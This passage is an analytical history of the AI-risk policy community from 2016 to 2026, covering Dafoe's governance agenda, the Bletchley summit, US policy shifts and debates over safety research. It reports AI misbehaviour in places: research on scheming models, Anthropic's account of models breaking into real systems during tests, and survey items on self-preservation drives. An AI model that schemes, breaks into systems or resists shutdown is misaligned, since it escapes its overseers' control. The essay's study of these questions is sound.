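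They argued that people with different politics should share some policy goals, because almost everyone has reason to avoid destruction by AI, and the chance of it would not be very small if people built superintelligence. So everyone should judge a policy partly by how much good safety research it would bring about. For similar reasons, they should care more than usual about whether countries can cooperate.

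The paper clearly covers loss of control, but it contains no requests to any particular group. The abstract of the 2016 version of *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* lists states, technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as the intended audience. Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that concrete policy options would "require further work". They offered a method for judging policy proposals, but hardly any proposals existed at the time.

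The Asilomar AI Principles came out of the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2017. The 23 principles include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict control of systems that can improve themselves. According to Belfield, several thousand AI researchers signed. The principles were a far more direct endorsement of concern about machine-intelligence risk than the Puerto Rico letter of 2015.

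The principles required little of governments, however, and no one was responsible for checking whether laboratories followed them. Unlike the biologists' guidelines of 1976, they had no backing from a funding agency. They were closer to a statement of shared values, which may be why they were easy to imitate. Belfield counts more than a dozen other sets of AI principles that followed.

### Misuse, and then a field called AI governance

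In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). It surveyed attacks the researchers expected to see soon if nobody prepared defences. The University of Cambridge (2018) listed threats such as rapid growth in cyber-crime, misuse of drones, and automated accounts that manipulate elections and the news.

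The report made four recommendations, including that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and that researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they choose to study. Cambridge called the report a "clarion call for governments and corporations". Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018) described the recommendations more modestly, as meant to draw attention to areas for further investigation rather than as specific policy proposals.

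The report does not count as work on machine-intelligence risk, because its subject was again machines that obey their users, but it did bring the right people together. The 26 included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Allan Dafoe from Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Belfield from Cambridge, and Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons. The report grew out of a workshop they had held in 2017. More than 50 news outlets covered it, according to GovAI (2018), the annual report of the Oxford group that prepared most of it.

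That August, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, gave the policy side of the subject a name and a programme. He distinguished AI safety, which concerns how to build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. He introduced the problem with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes, a year later, that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Nobody in the scenario knows which ability will come first, or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what to advise the laboratory, its government and everyone else.

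He listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship nearly impossible to overthrow.
- Great powers could go to war, either to stop a rival from getting ahead or because events moved too fast for people to manage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose values do not fully match human ones, which could lead to extinction.
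- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to keep pace.

Loss of control is one of four dangers here. Dafoe connected it to the others by pointing out that safety work takes time and money, and so is likely to suffer if laboratories or countries are racing each other.

Most of the agenda consists of questions, such as when a state might take control of AI research and whether countries could negotiate a global tax on AI companies. Dafoe wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks. The agenda would fail completely as a proposal to a government, but it satisfies Haas's wording better than anything before it because it set up work that others could join and continue. Dafoe thanked Yudkowsky, Amodei, Karnofsky, Tallinn, Jan Leike and Chris Olah, among others, for comments or discussion. By the end of 2018,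 his group had five full-time researchers and a circle of affiliates, and he had spoken at a hearing of a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence.

Early in 2019 Jason Matheny, who had directed the research agency of the American intelligence services, opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million. Helen Toner, who had contributed to both the misuse report and Dafoe's agenda, joined its leadership. Its staff wrote for American national security officials on topics like China's access to foreign technology and the immigration of AI specialists. This was the most conventional policy work any part of the network had done, and Washington was where such work was most likely to matter, but only a small part of it concerned loss of control.

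### Why research alone no longer seemed enough

The research-only strategy relied on one careful group building a safe machine first. By 2018, however, several companies were competing to build more capable AI, and a safety method is useless if the leading developers skip it. Suppose two laboratories are two months apart and a thorough safety test takes six months. Both may prefer that everyone run the test, but the leader will lose its lead if it runs the test alone. Bostrom and colleagues expected that a race would make developers less willing to invest in safety, wait for tests, or use control methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run.

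Dafoe concluded that good institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. Without them, he thought, perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough. This is nearly the reverse of the research-only strategy, and it probably goes too far. Institutions can't make laboratories use a safety method that nobody has invented, so they could be sufficient only if they could also stop development until someone invented one.

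Funding made it possible to act on the new view. According to Oxford's case study, Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI by late 2020. That was more than the $100 million that Yudkowsky in 2008 had thought would be hard to raise. Its grants included £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. Much of the total went to technical work, but part of it went to work on politics, and for the first time a political scientist could make a career of the subject.

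Progress in AI also became visible to people outside the field. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years earlier than many experts had expected. Governments soon wanted strategies for AI. Creighton noted in *Governing AI* (2018) that several nations and companies had started to develop policies, and Belfield credits AI researchers and campaigners with contributing to more than thirty national and international strategies. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to advise it.

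This was the official demand for advice that Michie's colleagues had lacked in 1972, but most of it concerned economic growth, bias, privacy and military advantage. A researcher who cared mainly about superintelligence could now get a meeting with officials, but would have to answer questions about those other subjects.

### The case against starting early

Some of the best arguments against early policy work come from people who were doing it. One is that nobody knew enough to write good rules. Dafoe admitted that the experts whose forecasts he cited had no known record of accuracy, and his scenario depended on not knowing which abilities would arrive first. A law passed in 2018 would have had to define dangerous AI based on the systems that existed then. In 1972, McCarthy had given much the same reason for waiting.

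Dafoe also worried about what would happen once the public took an interest. His example was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew of Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade people that the launch was not significant. But within months the public reaction had changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the agency that later funded much early AI research. Dafoe asked whether public opinion could push governments into overreacting to AI in the same way, and whether regulating or taxing AI companies might become a campaign issue. Once a subject divides the political parties, experts who have spoken on it may look partisan.

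The most serious objection is that warnings could start the race they were meant to prevent. Telling a government that AI may become powerful enough to be dangerous also tells it that AI may be worth having first. Dafoe expected that states might come to treat AI as a matter of national security and close off research that scientists had been publishing openly. His analysis leaves leading laboratories in a difficult position. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, they arguably should keep their methods from spreading, but secrecy would also make it easier for states to take control. Members of the network tried to limit the damage. In 2018 Toner and two colleagues published an article in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a contest that only America or China could win.

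Belfield makes the main argument against waiting, which is that experts have the most influence before others have settled the terms of a debate. He thought the subject would become less novel and more political over the following years, and that experts might be running out of time to shape it. If so, those who waited until they knew what to propose might find that nobody was still asking for their advice.

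The objections apply to some kinds of policy work more than to others. Detailed rules for superintelligence would have been premature in 2018, but a few researchers studying past technology races seem unlikely to have done much harm. The risk that experts' warnings would encourage a race is hard to assess, because China and the United States had their own commercial and military reasons to invest in AI. The warnings probably had little influence by comparison.

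### Haas's concept reaches AI

Researchers started to apply Haas's concept to AI during this period. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military AI?*, compared AI weapons with nuclear ones. Drawing on Adler's study of the network behind the 1972 treaty, he argued that organised epistemic communities can bring about arms control. He also argued that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon. He was less hopeful about human control of AI weapons, because he expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to what sociologists call normal accidents. These are failures caused by interactions between the parts of a complicated system, even when each part works as designed. He therefore thought that promises of "meaningful human control", the phrase at the centre of the 2015 letter, would be largely inadequate.

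This brings military AI a little closer to machine-intelligence risk, since an operator may be formally in charge of a weapon and still unable to stop it in time. Wiener made that point about fast machines in 1960. But an accident can happen without a machine that pursues its own goals, and Maas was writing about arms control.

Surabhi's (2019) master's thesis on AI developers and the military combined the concept with theories of how states turn an issue into a security threat. Belfield went furthest, applying the five conditions for influence that he took from Cross.

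| Condition | Belfield on the AI community | For machine-intelligence risk alone |
|---|---|---|
| New or complex issue | Met: AI's effects are uncertain and politically prominent | Met |
| Access to decision makers | Met: experts reach leaders in companies and governments, and anticipated what delegations would do in the weapons talks | Partly met, usually on other subjects |
| Policy field coherence | Met: there are good data on bias and on how often systems make mistakes | Not met: no data on machines that escape control |
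| Early phase of policy | Met: experts helped to set the terms of debate from 2015 | Met |
| Cohesive coalition | Fairly well met, except on military work | Uncertain |

The last column, which is not Belfield's, shows why his favourable verdict does not carry over to superintelligence. The data that strengthened the campaigners' case on biased algorithms do not support an argument about machines that do not exist. Belfield noticed a similar lack of evidence in the case for banning autonomous weapons, since nobody can measure the harm they do to civilians until armies use them.

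Some doubted this community's coherence even on its strongest subject. Belfield cites Maas and the strategist Kenneth Payne, who doubted that experts on military AI were united enough to repeat what Adler's arms controllers had done. Belfield replied that the experts had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, and that their campaign looked much like those against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. But he accepted that they had neither won a ban nor stopped military research, and that researchers willing to work with armed forces might prove more united than their opponents. The talks have since failed, which supports the sceptics, although the interests of powerful states may explain the failure more than any lack of cohesion among the experts.

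Belfield also attributes the community's successes to its members' bargaining power, which weakens the case for Haas's concept. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department programme, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Google may have given way because its staff were hard to replace. Belfield quotes a report that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. An epistemic community persuades people who are uncertain, whereas these employees could threaten to withhold labour that their managers needed. Belfield expected this power to shrink if universities trained more specialists.

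Maas was an affiliate of Dafoe's group, and Belfield worked at CSER and had contributed to the misuse report. Their use of Haas therefore shows that some people in the field had begun to think of themselves as a possible epistemic community and to study how earlier ones had succeeded. It is weaker evidence that they had actually formed such a community.

### When the policy enterprise began

The table gives a date for each reasonable reading of Haas's fourth criterion.

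| What counts as a policy enterprise | What first meets it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Joint campaigning by AI researchers on any danger | The campaign against autonomous weapons | 2013, with wide support from 2015 |
| A joint public position that covers machine-intelligence risk | The Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 |
| Continuing joint work on policy for machine-intelligence risk | Dafoe's agenda and the group around it | August 2018 |
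| A specific request to a government about loss of control, with wide support in the network | Nothing by the end of 2019 | After 2019 |

The most defensible date is 2018. Haas requires practices, which rules out a list of principles, and a particular set of problems, which rules out the weapons campaign. He does not require proposed legislation. The ozone scientists gathered information and advised officials for years before there was a treaty, and Dafoe's group had started to do both by 2018. Readers who think a policy enterprise must have a specific policy will prefer a later date.

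| | By 2017 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Shared by a network | Shared by a network, and consulted by governments, mainly on other risks |
| Normative beliefs | Shared by a network | Shared by a network |
| Causal beliefs | Shared by the network, and in part by the wider field | The same, with a first account of how institutions affect the danger |
| Validity standards | Shared for present systems, unsettled for superintelligence | Unchanged |
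| Policy enterprise | Held by individuals, with joint work beginning | Shared by a network, but with few definite proposals |

The network's causal beliefs changed in this period. Until then, its members had mainly explained how a machine could go wrong and had said much less about how policy could change the outcome. The argument about racing connected the danger to something governments can affect, because an agreement that slows every competitor gives each of them time for safety work. Nobody had tested that argument on AI. Dafoe and his colleagues relied on the history of other technologies and on abstract models, as the arms controllers had in the 1950s, and they had no agreed way to decide which comparisons were sound.

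## 2020 to 2026: influence on governments and the dispute over expertise

By the end of 2019, people worried about machine-intelligence risk had a network, funding and a policy agenda, but officials who sought their advice usually wanted to discuss other subjects. That changed after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, 28 governments had acknowledged that people might lose control of AI, and Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test advanced models. The attention also brought the network more scrutiny, including doubts about whether its members were experts on the risk as well as on AI itself.

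### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT was an unusual shock because nothing had gone wrong. It let people with no technical training see for themselves how capable AI had become. In March 2023 OpenAI released a much better model, GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for deep learning, began to warn publicly that machines might escape human control. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely.

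In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, and the institute eventually counted more than 30,000 signatures. The network had made no such specific, widely supported request to governments by 2019. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and neither did Yudkowsky, who thought six months far too short. No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to.

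In May 2023 the heads of AI laboratories, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone worried only about unemployment or faulty cars could sincerely have signed the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, but not this statement. It did not specify what would cause extinction or what anyone should do about it, which is probably why competitors could agree on it.

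The British government held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had worked as wartime codebreakers. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, accepted that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These governments had adopted the network's account of the danger and some of its vocabulary, but they committed only to research and further meetings.

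Members of the network then took up official posts, as Haas would expect. Paul Christiano, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley had commissioned. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. They reported that specialists disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Their job was to summarise the evidence, and they recommended no policies.

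### Washington loses interest and regains it

Official interest soon faded. By early 2025 the summit series that began at Bletchley had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted in Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*). President Trump had already revoked a 2023 order requiring developers to report their safety tests. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names that year, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government also opposed states' attempts to regulate advanced AI, fearing that rules would hold back the technology.

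The second shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the administration's statements and actions from that announcement. In June the president signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). An accord with the industry followed in September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But in October the president put Vance on a new "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super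 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord has no legal force, but on 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed on January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

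American states have gone further and passed binding laws. California's governor vetoed an ambitious bill in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended openness, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents, and the legislature included all three in a narrower act the next year. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes California's act, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

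A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, put these state laws at risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing AI models. The clause could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought this clause made it harmful overall. In July its sponsors introduced part of the framework separately as the FRONTIER Act, with support from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

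*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with what a coalition of safety and consumer groups requested from the Senate in September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

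| The coalition's request | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by government | No | Models need approval before release | Yes |
| Independent testing | By outside organisations | By outside organisations | By government evaluators inside the companies |
| States keep their stronger laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the SAFE draft addresses the speed of progress. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the process Good expected to cause an intelligence explosion. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

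### How much the experts caused

Experts influenced the content of these policies more than their timing. Between 2023 and 2026 the network's advice stayed much the same, while the American government adopted it, dropped it and then partly adopted it again. An election explains why the government dropped the advice, and Mythos seems to explain why it partly returned to it. This fits Cross's view of shocks.

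Their influence on content is easiest to trace in safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Researchers at Christiano's former organisation proposed the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first such framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and California later required large developers to publish theirs. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this approach. Companies also find it the easiest to accept, since they write the frameworks themselves. The network has had much less success with more demanding requests, such as a pause or an international limit on development.

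Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and finds that the AI safety movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting influence in either country. Kalish blames rivalry between the great powers. American leaders were receptive under President Biden, then turned to deregulation and strategic competition. China's government supported AI ethics principles and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

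Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, since Adler's arms controllers helped produce a treaty in the middle of the Cold War. American policy also became stricter in 2026 even though competition with China continued, and an intelligence chief now leads the task force. Officials focused on national security may ignore warnings about superintelligence and still act quickly on a model that can break into computers. Kalish's argument better explains why the two countries have not agreed to slow down, since each might fear that the other would continue.

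### The end of the research-only strategy

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had done the most to promote technical research as the answer. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would be its main focus. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), staff explained that they had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time. They were relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to "hit the brakes on frontier AI development" for a very long time. A worldwide halt is close to the unanimous strategies that Yudkowsky had considered unworkable in 2008, but MIRI adopted it because its staff now thought their original plan was even less likely to work.

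Others in the network also gave priority to political work. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, answered a survey in which they could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy work, lobbying of companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 percent.

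The organisers had selected people who already took the danger seriously, and some had read memos promoting particular priorities before they answered. The question was also about additional resources, so respondents who left out technical research may have thought it already had enough. Respondents as a group leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that first brought the network together, and most wanted to spend more on the risk that people might use AI to seize power.

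There is less agreement about what to ask of governments. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist and that serious regulation would probably remove most of the risk. MIRI wants development to stop because it thinks nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe. If MIRI is right, enforcing today's best practices would leave most of the danger in place.

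### Whether the network meets Haas's criteria

| | By 2019 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Shared by a network, and consulted mainly on other risks | Shared by a network, and consulted on this risk |
| Normative beliefs | Shared by a network | Shared by a network |
| Causal beliefs | Shared by the network, and in part by the wider field | The same, with disagreement about remedies |
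| Validity standards | Shared for present systems, unsettled for superintelligence | The same, with open dispute about how to interpret results |
| Policy enterprise | Shared by a network, with few definite proposals | Shared by a network, with definite proposals since 2023 |

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had already concluded that overlapping groups concerned with effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". Their definition, based on shared values and ways of producing knowledge, was looser than Haas's, so their conclusion does not establish whether outsiders recognise the members' expertise or whether the members' shared tests are adequate.

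They are more useful on how the community holds together, and describe four ways it makes and spreads knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university society, choose a job with help from a career adviser who shares its outlook, and discuss papers on the same forums as the people who wrote them. Cross would count this as strong cohesion. It also means the same people may teach newcomers both what to care about and what counts as evidence.

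### How safety researchers check their claims

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* develops this worry. Much safety research now happens in companies and nonprofits, and researchers often publish it online without peer review. Many of them live near one another, share friends and depend on the same donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has given the field more than $205 million since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible but shows how few sources of money there are.

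Research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers do not want, has drawn the most specific criticism. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several teams reported that chimpanzees could use signs to converse. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, then studied videotapes of a chimpanzee named Nim and concluded that it had mostly imitated its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research may repeat three weaknesses of the ape research, in which researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that the network helped to create.

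The comparison is persuasive when researchers infer an intention from a few striking transcripts, but weaker for repeated experiments. Researchers with access to a language model can return it to an earlier state, change a single word of its instructions, repeat this thousands of times and count the results, which nobody could do with Nim.

Researchers who bypass journals and conferences say that these venues are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some hand the task to chatbots. These are good reasons to publish before review, but they do not justify leaving the work unchecked afterwards.

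Access to models is a harder problem. Many researchers believe that they must join a company to study the best models, and outsiders cannot repeat experiments on models they cannot use. Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers. Another said it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Members of a close community may exaggerate a danger and their employers have reasons to play it down, but readers cannot assume that these biases cancel out.

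*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles to deal with such problems. Navaie argues that ordinary AI researchers need to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even under pressure. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests, the remaining 0.1 percent matters most. The code would have researchers register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, and commission at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim. If publishing details would be dangerous or reveal trade secrets, researchers would have to list what they withheld and why.

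Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With none in a sample of *n*, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval Navaie used is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

For ten papers this is 3.84 / 13.84, or about 28 percent. Independent checks could therefore occur in more than a quarter of papers, even if the ten were a fair sample. Navaie also coded the papers alone, so nobody had independently verified the finding. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, which suggests that they were not written carelessly. A larger study with two coders is under way. For now the code is one person's proposal, but Haas's third criterion requires tests that members have adopted.

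Evidence has also begun to come from outside the laboratory. The groups that wrote to the Senate cited AI models that had escaped human oversight that summer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes four cases where its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. The cases meet the first part of the definition of machine-intelligence risk but not the second, since the models did something nobody wanted and people could still stop and correct them. The break-ins are still better evidence than most of what Summerfield and colleagues criticise, because the owners of those systems could confirm them without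 interpreting a transcript.

### What the wider field believes

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about the reasons for their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and the results include:

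- 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- 51 percent agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control.
- 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.
- 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both the first statement and the third, so people can support concern about catastrophic risk without believing the network's account. The answers tended to form two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Wiener and Samuel had the same disagreement in 1960. Safety researchers almost unanimously rejected the claim about turning AI off, with an average score of 1.29, while academics averaged 2.93, close to neutral.

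Field also asked about familiarity with concepts, and about 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the tendency Omohundro illustrated in 2008 with the chess robot. The least concerned respondents knew least about such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining them better would help. But people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, so the survey cannot show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of concern came first. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship, and 90 percent of the people invited to take the survey did not respond.

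*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, which researchers had tried on AI in 1973. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design.

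If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks still exceeded 10 percent.

These figures are less alarming, and less informative about loss of control, than they look. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial damage alone. The "dangerous capabilities" category also combined misuse by people, misaligned goals and accidents. As a separate entry, AI that pursues unintended goals was not among the five most severe risks. Competition between developers was among them, which supports the argument about racing that Dafoe and colleagues made in 2018.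 The experts also thought developers and governments bore the most responsibility for preventing harm.

Together, the two surveys suggest that concern about severe harm from AI is now common among experts, but that outside the network, the belief that people may be unable to correct a machine is still a minority view, or at least a disputed one.

### Staff with a financial stake

Many of the network's best-known members work for companies that sell AI, so it matters whether they would pass Haas's withdrawal test. Companies themselves usually fail it. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but a licence can also keep out smaller competitors. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER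 Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and reads it as a victory of business interests over safety. Anthropic's motives are hard to know from outside, but a firm that proposes rules for its own products is acting as an interest group, whatever its founders believe.

By contrast, some employees have acted against their own interests. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. They resemble the corporate chemists who stood by the science of ozone depletion. Leike stayed in the industry, however, and soon joined Anthropic.

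These cases show that staff can put their beliefs ahead of their employer. But someone who leaves a company because it takes too little care has not shown any willingness to give up the belief that care is necessary. Better evidence of that willingness would come from safety researchers who announced that a danger they had built their careers on was smaller than they had thought, and there are few prominent examples.

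### AI ethics as a rival community

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions by algorithms, and usually trace them to the institutions that build and use the technology. They have their own values, causal beliefs and policy proposals, and the evidence for many of their claims is easier to check. Some accuse the safety network of diverting money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Engineers sometimes object that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system.

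In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between the two fields in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers using keyword lists and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields.

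The separation is probably less complete than that. In the collection, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. On the other hand, Roytburg and Miller left out papers published only online, where much safety research appears. They also cite support for the moratorium proposed in a 2023 letter as common ground, although Timnit Gebru and other leading ethics researchers publicly criticised the letter for dwelling on imagined dangers.

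AI ethics researchers therefore look like a second epistemic community, or something close to one. They compete with researchers on machine-intelligence risk more for attention than over the truth about superintelligence, since an algorithm can discriminate today whether or not a later machine escapes control. The two groups' policy aims also overlap, because independent audits and legal liability would help with both problems. The organisations that asked the Senate for binding rules in September 2026 included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen.
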